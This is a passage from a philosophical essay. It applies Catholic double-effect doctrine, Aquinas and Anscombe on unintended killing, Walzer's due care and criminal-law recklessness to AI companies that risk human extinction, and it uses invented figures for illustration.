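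Wicker was right that a person may not choose whichever description of his act suits him. He pointed out that juries decide every day whether somebody dropped poison into a teacup by accident or on purpose. But his argument implies that foreseeing an effect that is certain to follow makes it part of the act. A dentist and the patient who asks for an extraction both know it will hurt, yet neither intends the pain. On Wicker's argument, every crew that bombed a munitions factory knowing a family lived beside it would be guilty of murder, which Anscombe and the tradition deny. Wicker also defined a side effect as one for which a person is not answerable, but the usual doctrine holds people answerable for side effects too, which is why it requires a proportionate reason.

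### The problem of closeness

Philosophers call the difficulty that divided Quinlan and Wicker the problem of closeness. Some effects seem so close to what a person chooses to do that he cannot plausibly deny intending them, but it is hard to say how close an effect must be. A terror bomber might say that he does not need the inhabitants of a city to die, only to look dead until their government surrenders, and that he would be glad if they all got up again afterwards. His claim is absurd, but it is consistent with a narrow account of intention. A broad account such as Wicker's rules out his claim, but it also rules out the dentist's. McMahan observed that there is no generally accepted test of closeness, and gave the example of small nuclear weapons used on a European battlefield, where many people living nearby would predictably die.

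The theologian Oliver O'Donovan, quoted in First Things' *Collateral Damage*, proposed testing an attack by asking whether it would have lost its point if the expected harm to civilians had somehow never happened. The bombing of Hiroshima would have lost its point if the inhabitants had fled, but an attack on an empty Murmansk would still have destroyed the headquarters there. The test fails for a bomber who wants people only to look dead, but it gives a sensible answer in most real cases. Under this test, the objection to bombing Murmansk is the number of people killed for the sake of one headquarters, which seems to be the right objection.

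These writers' disagreement matters less for AI, which none of them was discussing, than one might expect. An AI company's managers pass O'Donovan's test as easily as they answered Dworkin's question about the two machines. Wicker's argument does not apply to them either, because it concerns deaths that are certain. If a company believes its system has a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone, an honest observer would not describe what the company is doing as killing everyone.

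An honest observer, though, would say that the company is training a model at a one-in-fifty risk to every human life. Managers who leave out the risk when they describe the project to their board or the public are doing what Wicker's driver did with the bees.

Wicker suggested that the driver could clear himself by fitting a net over the windscreen, with a mesh that let flies through and kept most bees out. If a few bees still got through, their deaths would be genuine side effects, and only then would it make sense to ask whether there were too many of them. Wicker knew of no equivalent for nuclear weapons. He thought accurate aiming was not nearly good enough, because planning to avoid killing people is different from preventing their deaths. Technology has since weakened his case a little. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan contrasts an early submarine missile, so inaccurate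 that he calls it indiscriminate, with a current American bomb that is far more accurate and can be set to a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's power. Against an isolated target, such a bomb might meet Wicker's demand.

For an AI company, the equivalent of the net would be a dependable way of keeping a system under control. On Wicker's account, the driver has to fit the net before he can ask whether the remaining deaths are proportionate. By the same reasoning, a company that has barely tried to control its system could not defend itself by listing the system's benefits.

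### Walzer's demand that soldiers accept some of the cost

Walzer thought that double effect, as theologians usually stated it, let soldiers off too easily. He illustrated this with the memoir of Frank Richards, a private in the First World War. Richards and his comrades were clearing a French village by throwing bombs into cellars where German soldiers might be hiding. Because civilians might be there too, they shouted down first. At one cellar they shouted twice, heard nothing and were about to pull the pins when a young woman came up the steps. Her family had been too frightened to answer. Richards wrote that if she had not come up, they "would have innocently murdered them all".

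The shout was dangerous, because Germans in the cellar could have come out firing. Walzer pointed out that double effect in its usual form did not require Richards to shout. Richards was attacking legitimate targets, civilian deaths did not help him, and over the whole village the military gain would probably have outweighed the harm. Yet Walzer thought that Richards had done only what we expect of any decent soldier. Walzer therefore rewrote the condition about intention so that a soldier must aim only at the good effect and also try to reduce the bad one, "accepting costs to himself".

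Walzer took a contrasting case from a journalist's account of the Korean War. When a column of American troops came under fire on a road, they took cover and called in tanks, and then aircraft, which killed any civilians who happened to be on the hillside. More than an hour later, a platoon climbed towards the machine guns on foot. Walzer held that a patrol should have gone first, although some of its members might have died.

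He did not think anyone could say exactly how much risk soldiers must accept, because it varies with the target, the urgency and the available technology. He would not say, for example, that a one-in-ten chance of killing civilians was acceptable and three-in-ten was not. Civilians have a right to due care, he said, much as people on a street have a right to strict safety standards when workmen repair the gas main. If an explosion is imminent in the next street, the workmen may relax those standards without violating anyone's rights. Due care is separate from proportion. A commander who has taken every precaution must still call off an attack that would kill too many people for what it gains, and a proportionate attack must still be carried out with care.

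If Walzer's rule applies to AI developers, they must make a different kind of sacrifice from the one Richards made. He made the family safer by putting himself in danger. AI researchers already share everyone else's danger, but this does not make anyone safer. A company would help other people by using more of its computing power for testing, releasing its products later or cancelling a profitable system that its staff do not understand. A company that has made no such sacrifice has not met Walzer's condition, however sincerely its managers hope that nobody will die.

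### Applying the conditions to a frontier AI system

The nuclear argument closest to the AI case is about an accident. McGray (1985), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, defended the American bishops' conditional acceptance of deterrence. He treated deterrence as an act with a good effect, preventing nuclear attack, and a bad one, the risk that the United States would fire its weapons through accident, mistake or weakness under pressure, or would provoke the other side into firing its own. He thought the arrangement met double effect's conditions about intention and means, provided the government aimed only at military targets and had no settled intention to retaliate.

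McGray had most trouble with the requirement of a proportionate reason, because nobody knew how likely a disaster was. He compared the two powers to enemies pointing guns at each other in a small room full of children. If you lower your gun, you will almost certainly die, along with the children near you, but if the standoff goes on forever, somebody will eventually fire. Because disarming unilaterally would also be disastrous, he concluded that deterrence was permissible, but only for a while and only if governments worked desperately to find a way out.

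The same four conditions can be applied to a company that wants to train a frontier AI system, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable existing systems. The first condition, that the act be good or neutral in itself, is easy to meet. Training a model consists of running calculations on many computer chips, and most models have harmed nobody. A critic could say that creating something one may be unable to control is wrong in itself, but if that is because it might kill people, the objection belongs under the condition of proportionate reason.

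The traditional condition about intention is also easy to meet, but it includes a duty to achieve the good effect without the bad one where possible. A company that refuses a safer method does not show that it wants people to die, but it can no longer justifiably claim that the danger was an unavoidable side effect of the cure.

The third condition is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one. Human extinction would not help anyone cure a disease, so the condition is met. But suppose a company's managers skip a month of safety tests in order to launch before a trade fair. They do not intend the deaths that may follow, but they do intend to skip the tests as a means of saving time. The third condition does not forbid this, because skipping a test is not an evil in the way that killing is. It is still a clear failure of due care, and the fact that the managers did not intend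 the deaths does not excuse it.

Most of the argument must therefore be about the fourth condition, proportionate reason, and about whether the company could achieve the same good less dangerously (necessity).

### An illustrative example

The following figures are invented to show how proportion and necessity work. A company has a system that would speed up medical research enough to save 20 million lives a year. If it releases the system now, there is a 2 per cent chance that everyone will die. With a world population of eight billion, that is an average of 160 million deaths. If it first spends two more years on safety research, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, or an average of 40 million deaths. Ignoring some small corrections, the totals over the next ten years are as follows.

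| Choice | Lives saved by medicine | Average deaths from the system | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 200 million | 160 million | +40 million |
| Release after two years | 160 million | 40 million | +120 million |

If the only alternative is never to release the system, the company appears to have a proportionate reason for releasing it now. It no longer has that reason if it can wait. The managers cannot count all 200 million lives as the benefit of releasing now, because they could still save 160 million of those people if they waited. Releasing now saves the other 40 million by providing cures two years earlier, but the extra danger means a loss of 120 million lives.

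Waiting is not always better. If two years of research reduced the danger only to 1.8 per cent, the balance after waiting would be 16 million, and releasing now would be better. Delay can also be dangerous in itself. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a laboratory should develop AI, separates the danger of moving to more capable systems from the danger of existing ones. A pause removes only the first danger, and only while it lasts, so another month of research is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from later development by more than the danger people face during that month. If existing systems had a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, the two-year delay in the original example would add 16 million deaths on average, though it would still be the better choice.

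The company may also be unable to take the safer route alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that companies racing to build AI are caught in a collective action problem, and that halting the race would require all the relevant companies and governments to cooperate. Whether or not "others will build it anyway" is a good excuse, a company that relies on it should at least want and support an agreement to halt the race, just as McGray's governments had to look for a way to disarm together.

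### The case for going ahead

The strongest argument that the benefits could justify a very large risk is in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom does not mention double effect, but his argument supplies the justification that its fourth condition requires. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within some decades.

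His simplest calculation assumes that people today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human beings, gave everybody the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to one in three.

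When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay depends on how dangerous the system is and how quickly safety research is improving it, so he does not say that a company should launch at any risk below the limit. A short wait is enough if research progresses very fast, and waiting achieves little if it hardly progresses, so the best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow but still useful. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to examine. In many of his models, they should therefore build it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. In one version, they run repeated safety tests and wait longer if the system keeps failing them.

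Someone who judged AI development by double effect could accept much of this. The company would be pursuing an enormous good and would take real precautions, including a pause at its own expense when it had most to gain from launching. It could argue, as in Walzer's gas main example, that an emergency justifies lower standards than usual, and 170,000 deaths a day are an emergency by any ordinary measure. Like McGray, Bostrom denies that there is a safe option, though the danger he points to is old age and disease rather than Soviet domination.

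But the 97 per cent figure shows how far averages can depart from what most people would call a proportionate reason. At that level of risk, almost everyone would lose their remaining years in return for a small chance of living more than a thousand years. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and allowing for this makes the best policy in his models more cautious. The surgery analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a surgeon normally operates on a sick patient who has consented, whereas an AI company would be operating on everyone, including healthy children.

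### The case against

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) asks readers to imagine riding in a taxi towards a bridge that is opening. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing the passenger, two close relatives and the driver. Anyone sane would refuse. Häggström compares this with the decision to release a new AI model. He grants that the model could do vastly more good than saving five minutes, but it also puts eight billion people at risk instead of the four in the taxi, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability of disaster. Unlike the driver, the developers also have not asked the people they put at risk.

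Häggström argues that some level of risk must be too small to worry about, because even crossing the street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He does not go as far as concluding that no benefit could ever offset the loss of everyone. Where the acceptable level of risk lies is a question about probability thresholds. But he insists that developers must show that the risk is small before they release a system, and he thinks they have failed to do so.

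Releasing the system now would kill either nobody or everybody, so the 160 million deaths in the example above are an average that matches no possible outcome. If the system kills everybody, no one will be left to recover, rebuild or benefit from the medicine. If future generations count, the loss is far greater than eight billion lives. Häggström reports Bostrom's estimate that as many as ten thousand trillion people could live on Earth in the future, in which case a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an average loss of ten billion lives.

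Bostrom deliberately left future people out of his 2026 calculations, saying he was examining only the interests of those already alive. Häggström objected angrily in *Full speed ahead!* that this choice produces the conclusion in favour of speed, and that many living people care about future generations too. The objection is strong, since Bostrom himself had earlier shown that once future people count, even a very long delay can be worth it if it makes extinction less likely. A traditional Christian would have further reasons to care about humanity's survival, but even without them, a manager who claims a proportionate reason cannot leave out most of what he is putting at risk.

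The restrictive reading also relies on necessity. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, compares AI developers to the physicists of the Manhattan Project. He says that if he had joined the project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop work once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb. In general, he would help develop a dangerous technology only if there were "truly no better way". This is stricter than the rule in the example above, where a company may take the dangerous route if the safer one is slow enough. But the two rules agree whenever a short delay would make development much safer.

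Another difficulty is who makes the estimates. In a preface written in 2006, Walzer considered the argument that invading Iraq in 2003 would be less costly in the long run than containing Saddam Hussein indefinitely. He answered that this held only if one was optimistic about the war's costs, and that leaders are not morally allowed such optimism when they are imposing the risks on other people. This seems to apply more strongly to a company that estimates the danger of its own product.

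Double effect has never required consent. The doctrine may permit an air raid on a munitions factory even though the people who live beside it have not agreed to one. Häggström still thinks that consent matters, and he complains that Bostrom does not mention it. But he admits that the medical version of consent cannot be transferred directly to technologies that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could ever carry out such a project, and if some people have no veto, they have not given informed consent. He proposes that developers seek a democratic decision by a well-informed public, and in his reply to Bostrom he sets the minimum at the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could not consent on behalf of the people it outvoted, so its agreement would not make the gamble equivalent to an operation on a willing patient. Requiring it would, however,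 stop a few executives from deciding alone that the benefits are large enough.

### Fairness instead of totals

Grisez, Finnis and Boyle rejected this kind of weighing, so they could not accept the worked example. They instead judged side effects by fairness, using a test close to the Golden Rule. Roughly, a person may accept a side effect that harms others only if he would think it reasonable for someone else to accept it when the harm fell on him or on people he loved. This test belongs to what they called "common morality", a phrase reported in Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*.

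In one of Walzer's wartime examples, Free French pilots had to bomb factories in occupied France, knowing that they would kill French workers and people living nearby. They accepted greater danger to themselves to kill fewer civilians. Fairness would require them to take similar care when bombing a German town, even if weighing military gains against civilian losses allowed them to take less.

AI developers do not pass this test merely because they and their children would die along with everyone else. They chose the gamble, they expect to become rich from it, and many of them find the work exciting. A fairer test is whether they would accept the same risk if they were healthy subsistence farmers who had never heard of the company and had little prospect of receiving its medicines. If the managers would call it reckless for a foreign company to impose this risk on them, they cannot justify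 imposing it on others by pointing to a larger number of patients who would benefit.

However, the test does not always favour caution. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early than people who are young and comfortable. A woman with a fatal illness could ask the healthy whether they would still insist on two more years of safety research if they were dying. They could answer that delay leaves her with an illness nobody gave her, while early release would expose billions of people to a new danger that somebody chose to create. The difference is real, and Anscombe's distinction between what we do and what we fail to prevent supports it. But their answer is better if they are using the two years to make the system safer and paying for whatever treatment she can have in the meantime.

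## The view that reckless killing is wrong enough without intention

Christian moralists have never thought that only intentional killing is grave. They have also applied the commandment against killing to people who cause deaths through carelessness, greed or indifference. Someone who follows them can condemn a dangerous AI project without showing that anybody meant to kill. On this view, writers on nuclear weapons concentrated on intention because governments had planned to destroy cities, but a company that recklessly risks everyone's life also breaks the commandment.

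### Aquinas on accidental killing

Theologians drew the doctrine of double effect from the article *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*. In the next article, Aquinas considered whether a person who kills by chance is guilty of murder. He argued that a purely accidental death is nobody's sin, because every sin is voluntary and chance events are not. But he added that a person who ought to have removed the cause of a death, and did not, is "in a sense guilty of voluntary homicide".

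Aquinas thought a person could be guilty of a killing he did not intend if he was doing something he should not have been doing at all, or if he was doing something lawful without enough care. His example of carelessness was Lamech, a descendant of Cain who, in a Jewish tradition about the book of Genesis, killed a man he had mistaken for a wild animal. Lamech did not mean to kill anybody, but Aquinas still held him guilty because he should have taken more care.

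Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, illustrates the rule with a woman felling a tree. If she is deep in a forest where hardly anyone goes and looks around first, she is not guilty when the tree kills a walker she could not see. If she fells it in a residential neighbourhood without checking and it kills someone, she is guilty even if it never occurred to her that anyone might be passing.

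Aquinas did not say that such people are as bad as murderers. In the older English translation, the careless man does not escape "being guilty of murder", but the Latin word, *homicidium*, is broader, and the translation Weiss uses has "homicide". Aquinas also held that the death is only indirectly voluntary, because the person failed to prevent it.

His rule about unlawful activities is harsher. A company that lied to a regulator in order to release its system would be guilty of any deaths that followed, even if its engineers had been careful. This seems unfair in some cases. A poacher whose bullet glances off a stone and kills a walker would be guilty of homicide, while a gamekeeper who fired the same shot with the same care would be innocent. The rule seems less unfair to the company, since the regulator it deceived was there to prevent such deaths.

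Weiss believes Aquinas went much further and forbade any action that foreseeably kills an innocent person, even if the agent does not intend the death. He points out that Aquinas's permission to kill in self-defence concerns an attacker, who is not innocent. He also cites Aquinas's use of the parable in which servants offer to pull up the weeds in a wheat field. The servants mean no harm to the wheat, but their master stops them because they would uproot it too. Aquinas concluded that rulers must let the wicked live if killing them would endanger the good.

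If Weiss is right, the question of intention never arose where the victims were innocent, and no medical advance could justify releasing an AI system that its makers expected to kill. He admits that his reading departs from most scholarship and that Aquinas never explicitly discussed the killing of bystanders in war. Aquinas blamed people for lack of care, and Weiss infers that anyone who acts despite a known danger must be at least as guilty. That inference is doubtful, because a person can foresee a death and still have taken all the care he owes. In an example from Cavanaugh (2015), *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe*, a submarine crew shut the flood doors to save the ship, knowing that the men on the wrong side will drown, and nobody would call the crew careless.

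The reading is also hard to apply to small risks. Weiss usually writes about deaths that are likely, and a disaster with a one-in-fifty chance is unlikely. In one place he includes deaths that are merely probable, but if any probability of death counts, even building a road would be forbidden, because roads carry some risk of death.

### Mortal danger in the Catechism

In the *Catechism*, the Church first addresses direct and intentional killing, which it calls a sin that "cries out to heaven for vengeance". In paragraph 2269, it turns to other ways of causing or risking death, and forbids "exposing someone to mortal danger without grave reason". It teaches that a person who kills unintentionally is not morally responsible for the death, unless he acted "without proportionate reasons" in a way that brought it about. In that case, he has committed a grave offence.

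These are separate rules, and the one about mortal danger fits AI better because a company breaks it by taking the risk, whether or not anybody dies. Homicide can be charged only after a death, and after human extinction nobody would be left to bring the charge.

The same paragraph contains a closer parallel to a business. The Church teaches that people whose "usurious and avaricious dealings" lead to hunger and death "indirectly commit homicide" and are responsible for it. A merchant who hoards grain during a famine is guilty even though he does not want his customers to die and would make more money in the long run if they lived. His customers do starve, whereas an AI company may never harm anyone. But the Church uses the word homicide for deaths that people cause unintentionally by trading for profit.

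The managers of an AI company could still accept paragraph 2269 in full and argue that curing disease is a grave reason for exposing people to danger. They could even cite the paragraph in their defence, because it also forbids refusing help to a person in danger, and millions of sick people are in danger now.

### Anscombe on murder without an intention to kill

Anscombe did not explain in the Truman pamphlet how much unscrupulousness turns a side effect into murder, but she returned to the subject in her 1982 lecture "Action, Intention and 'Double Effect'", which Cavanaugh quotes. There she proposed what she called the principle of side-effects, which states that the ban on murder does not cover every death that people cause without intending it. If it did, nobody could build roads or send ships to sea, because some deaths are sure to result. She immediately added that such deaths are often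 murder.

Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, reconstructs Anscombe's theory from this lecture, the essay "Murder and the Morality of Euthanasia" and her unpublished papers. Anscombe thought that murder has a hard core, the intentional killing of the innocent, surrounded by a "penumbra" of unintended killings that also count as murder. One of her examples is a man who burns down a house for the insurance money without caring whether anyone is inside, and kills somebody. Another is the father in Plato's *Euthyphro*, who left a labourer tied up without food or shelter and watched with indifference as he died of exposure. As Stuchlik explains, such people show a callous disregard for life that is as heinous as some intentional killings, or worse. Murder differs from lesser kinds of homicide in how heinous it is, so it would be unreasonable not to call them murderers.

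Like the arsonist, the managers of an AI company want only money, though they may also want cures. The arsonist knows that the house will burn but not whether anyone is in it, while the managers know that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people but not whether it will happen. Anscombe faulted the arsonist for not caring, and managers who ignored warnings from their own safety staff would deserve the same criticism. Managers who worry about the danger and spend heavily to reduce it are not indifferent, though they may still be wrong to continue.

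Anscombe also described an unintended killing that is plainly not murder. She adapted a real case about a thief called Smith, who drove off when the police stopped him and zigzagged to shake off an officer clinging to his car. The officer fell into oncoming traffic and died. In her version, Smith is driving a bomb out of town and has no time to explain. An AI developer who thinks he is racing to save the sick may see himself the same way. But unlike Smith, who had seconds to act and had not made the bomb, the developer has had years to explain himself and is building the system that may kill people.

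Many disputed cases lie between the arsonist and the heroic Smith, and Anscombe thought that people had to assess risks and balance good against evil to settle them. In the lecture she observed that we accept dangerous surgery, ships and airlines more easily because we think of the deaths as "either remote or uncertain". Cavanaugh develops this point by arguing that running an airline is not murder, because airlines know that some flights will crash but not which ones. He argues that sending up a particular plane, knowing for certain that it would kill people, would be murder even if nobody intended the deaths.

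An AI system with a one-in-fifty chance of killing everyone falls between the two. Its makers are not certain that it will kill, but they know which system is dangerous. Suppose an airline sold tickets for a flight that its own engineers gave a one-in-fifty chance of crashing. This might not be murder on Cavanaugh's account, but it would still be monstrous, and the airline could not defend itself by citing its spending on maintenance.

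### Riedener's argument about extinction

Most of these arguments treat extinction as a very large number of killings. Riedener asks what would be wrong with extinction apart from the killings, and finds three answers in Aquinas. He considers only cases where humanity destroys itself and no other intelligent species succeeds it.

One answer comes from natural law, the idea that God's plan for human beings can be seen in their natural inclinations. Aquinas thought that individuals could remain celibate but that humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If we died out, we would permanently fail in that duty and in every other human purpose, since they all depend on our being alive. Riedener also argues that extinction would destroy the most valuable part of the physical world, since in Aquinas's view human beings are the only physical creatures made in God's image.

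Riedener's remaining answer is about pride, which Aquinas considered the worst of sins. Pride in this sense means reaching for powers that belong to God, such as power over life and death. Riedener points out that in most scenarios of self-inflicted extinction, people lose control of a technology they believed they had mastered. This makes pride especially relevant to AI. People can be guilty of it while sincerely trying to do good, for example if their laboratory overestimates its ability to control a system.

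Riedener then considers arguments that Christians need not do anything about the danger. One is that God would not let humanity die out. Riedener replies that Christians check their brakes and stop at red lights as carefully as anyone else, rather than relying on providence. He adds that the Bible has many more passages about destruction than promises of a long future.

Another argument is that if we did destroy ourselves, we would not have intended it. Riedener calls this "a non-starter", and replies with his example of a driver who speeds over a crosswalk to reach a meeting on time. He draws on Aquinas's discussion of self-defence for three factors that determine whether a person may accept a foreseen evil: how good the intended good is, how bad the evil is, and whether the harmful act is necessary. In the case of extinction, the evil is enormous. Riedener also thinks that research on safety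 and better political arrangements would make the technologies less dangerous while preserving most of their benefit. He concludes that these measures are "absolutely obligatory".

The driver example makes this look easier than it is, because arriving on time at a meeting is worth almost nothing. If Bostrom is right that 170,000 people die every day whom superintelligence might save, delay has a serious downside, and Riedener cannot assume that the downside of precautions is small. He may still be right about what a company should do. In the invented example of the medical system, waiting two years led to 40 million deaths and was still the better choice. But judging the company requires weighing the harm of delay against its benefits, and we can condemn the driver without doing that.

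The last objection Riedener considers is that extinction is a distant problem and Christians owe more to the people around them. Aquinas did think that we should love those close to us more, and that this affects whom we should help. Riedener answers that preventing our own extinction is a perfect negative duty, a strict duty not to do something, rather than a form of help. It is wrong to do something that will kill a person next month and, other things being equal, just as wrong if the person will die in a thousand years. Nobody can discharge this duty by doing good elsewhere, so a company could not make up for endangering the world by giving its profits to the poor. Riedener adds that a Christian may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk, even if killing one scientist would make everyone safer.

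This seems right about companies, but the duty is less strict than it sounds. Riedener accepts that a sufficient good may justify a foreseen evil, so the technology's own benefits can justify the risk if they are great enough, although charity elsewhere cannot. He also has to amend Aquinas, who thought that consequences that rarely follow from an act do not make it worse.

Riedener's conclusion is also less secure for people who are not building AI. He treats humanity as a single agent, and a humanity that destroyed itself would have broken a negative duty, as would an AI company that destroyed humanity. But he also wants ordinary Christians to give money to reduce the risk. A nurse who does so is protecting people from something that others are doing, which looks much more like charity than like keeping a negative duty.

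### Recklessness in criminal law

Lawyers have had to define these kinds of fault more exactly than theologians have. The *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for state laws, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person acts knowingly if he is aware that a result is "practically certain". He acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and this departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

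*Model Penal Code (MPC) Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)* uses these kinds of fault to divide killings into murder, manslaughter and negligent homicide. The right-hand column applies them to an imagined AI company whose system has killed people.

| State of mind | Offence | What it would mean for the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose or knowledge | Murder | They wanted people to die, or were practically certain that they would |
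| Recklessness with extreme indifference to human life | Murder | They knew of the danger and did not care |
| Recklessness | Manslaughter | They knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregarded it |
| Negligence | Negligent homicide | They did not notice the risk, and should have |

American lawyers therefore agree with Anscombe that some people who kill without intending to are murderers, but they disagree about which ones. Under the New York Courts' jury instructions, taking a grave risk with someone's life is not enough for murder, "no matter how grave or substantial the risk of death was". The defendant must also have been someone who "simply does not care" whether he does grievous harm. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *Recommendations for Chapter 2 of the Revised Criminal Code* would instead define extreme indifference by conduct, as an extreme departure from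 the proper standard of care. AI managers who lay awake worrying about their system but released it anyway with hopelessly inadequate safeguards could be murderers under the D.C. test but not under New York's.

*Murder comparative studies* (2015) reports that Australian jurisdictions also disagree about whether a person who realises that he will probably cause grievous bodily harm is as blameworthy as one who intends it. Even where the law treats the two as equally blameworthy, this rule would not cover managers who put the danger at one in fifty, because those managers do not think that harm is probable.

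Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue in *Crime and Culpability* that recklessness is the basic form of fault. On their account, everyone who deserves blame has chosen to put other people at risk for reasons that are not good enough. A typical murderer imposes a very high risk for a very bad reason. They also think that someone who takes an unjustified risk deserves the same blame whether or not anyone is hurt. If they are right, proof that AI managers did not intend to kill matters only as evidence of their reasons for taking the risk. That evidence can still reduce their blame, because someone who needs his victims to be in danger usually has a worse reason for endangering them than someone who would be glad to see them safe.

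The rule against recklessness is weaker than it first appears, because it forbids only "unjustifiable" risks to other people's lives. Stuchlik reports that Anscombe argued against the common idea that "murder" means wrongful killing. If it did, the commandment against murder would only tell us not to kill people when we should not, and we would have to know already that a killing was wrong before we could apply it. The rule against recklessness has the same defect. The managers of an AI company will agree that no one may ever take an unjustifiable risk, because they think their own risk is justifiable. Truman's defenders could not answer Anscombe's charge this way, because she could say, without first settling whether he was justified, that he had chosen the deaths of innocent people as a means.

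The defect is only partial, because some failures of care are obvious without any weighing. We can see that Lamech should have looked again without knowing the value of venison. If a company's engineers ask for a week to run a test that could reveal a fatal flaw, and the managers refuse because they have already booked the launch party, a critic can fault the managers without estimating how many lives the product will save.

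### Whether scale can make up for the lack of intention

Suppose a man poisons his aunt for her money, and the managers of an AI company take a one-in-fifty chance of killing eight billion people. Riedener conceded that intending extinction might be worse than foreseeing it, and intending a single death is surely worse than foreseeing one. But both comparisons assume equal harm, and the managers' decision kills 160 million people on average, while the poisoner kills one.

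The poisoner does seem worse in one respect, because he has decided that a particular woman should die, while the managers have not decided that anyone should. Putting more people at risk does not change the managers' attitude to any one of them. This is presumably why, under the New York instructions, a jury may not infer from the size of a risk alone that a defendant did not care about human life.

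But scale also affects how much care a person owes. Someone stacking chairs may only need to glance over his shoulder before stepping back, but someone who took no more care while moving explosives in a crowded station would show contempt for the passengers. AI managers who took only the precautions usual for a new phone app, when every human life was at stake, would show similar contempt. Anscombe counted unintended killings as murder when the killer's disregard for life was heinous enough, and by that standard an otherwise ordinary lapse could be murderous because of what was at stake.

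The argument works only against people who take too little care given the size of the danger. A company that had spent heavily to reduce the risk to almost nothing would not be close to murder, even though it could in theory still kill everyone. A company can make a reckless project acceptable by making it safe enough. This is an important difference from the nuclear case, because a government cannot make bombing a city's inhabitants acceptable by doing it more carefully.

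An act that Anscombe's tradition does not absolutely forbid can still be worse than one that it does. An absolute prohibition rules out an act whatever it would achieve, but does not imply that the act is worse than every other. Gambling with the whole of humanity for a trivial reason is probably worse than poisoning one person, but it does not follow that anyone may poison a scientist to prevent the gamble.

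### Developers who do not believe in the danger

These arguments have mostly concerned managers who accept that their system might kill everyone, but many developers may think the danger is imaginary. Under the Model Penal Code, a manager who sincerely believes this cannot be reckless, because he is not consciously disregarding a risk. At most he is guilty of negligent homicide, the lowest grade. According to *§ 31.10 Criminal Homicide*, the drafters thought that nobody should be convicted of a crime as serious as manslaughter without being aware of the risk. Alexander and Ferzan do not think that negligence deserves blame at all.

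Aquinas was stricter and did not excuse Lamech, who sincerely believed that he was killing an animal. Anscombe took a position between the two. In one of her examples, a man pours his wife a glass of petrol that he has every reason to think is gin, and she dies. Anscombe held that this is a tragic accident and not murder of any kind. But she also thought that ignorance can be voluntary, either because a person chooses not to find out or because he carelessly fails to find out what he could and should have known. He is then answerable for what he did in ignorance. She still considered killing through negligence a lesser crime than murder.

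Anscombe's account avoids an odd result of the legal one, which can blame people less because they learned less about a danger. Two companies might be building equally dangerous systems. One studies the danger for a year and concludes that there is a one-in-fifty chance of disaster, while the other never looks. If both go ahead, the first company's managers are reckless and the second's are at worst negligent. Anscombe would ask why the second company's managers never looked. If they preferred not to know, they chose their ignorance, and it is little excuse. A manager who cancels a safety study for fear of the results already suspects that the system may be dangerous.

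A developer who has studied the arguments, paid for tests and still doesn't believe his system is dangerous is harder to judge. Lamech could have settled the matter by looking again, but no single test will show whether a future AI system would kill people. If such a developer has honestly done what he can and turns out to be wrong, he may be more like the man with the gin. A developer who reasonably but wrongly thought his system was safe did not knowingly take a serious risk, which is what the rule against recklessness forbids. His case differs from an intentional killing, such as ending a patient's life to relieve suffering, where the *Catechism* teaches that an honest error of judgment "does not change the nature of this murderous act" because the person still meant to kill.

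But few developers can plausibly claim that the danger never occurred to them. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. A developer may think they are mistaken, perhaps with good reason. Suppose, though, that a friend with better eyesight had told Lamech that the shape in the bushes looked like a man. Lamech might still have been fairly sure that it was a deer, but he could not have said afterwards that he knew of no risk.

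## The view that nuclear ethics already condemned unintended catastrophe

Popes and bishops condemned aiming at civilians, but for sixty years they also argued that nuclear weapons were wrong because a war might start by accident or escape everyone's control. This gives reason to dispute an assumption behind the arguments so far, that nuclear ethics was mainly about intention and that anyone who wants to condemn an unintended catastrophe has to turn to Aquinas on carelessness or to the criminal law. On this reading, the Church had already judged that leaders may not expose humanity to a disaster nobody wants. AI would be a new case of the same wrong, and the contrast between it and nuclear war is overdrawn.

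Supporters of this view have to piece it together from documents that popes, bishops and their advisers wrote for other purposes, and some of these documents support it more strongly than others.

### War by chance

Six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII warned in the encyclical *Pacem in Terris* (Vatican, 1963) that a nuclear war might begin through "some chance and unforeseen circumstance", though he found it hard to believe that anyone would dare to take responsibility for starting one. He added that if governments kept testing nuclear devices, the tests alone could seriously endanger various forms of life on earth.

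Testing is probably the part of nuclear policy most like AI development. People who set off a test explosion are not attacking anyone, and the fallout doesn't help them learn whether the device works. Before the first test, physicists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere. But John was writing about tests "for war purposes", and he mentioned them in a single sentence.

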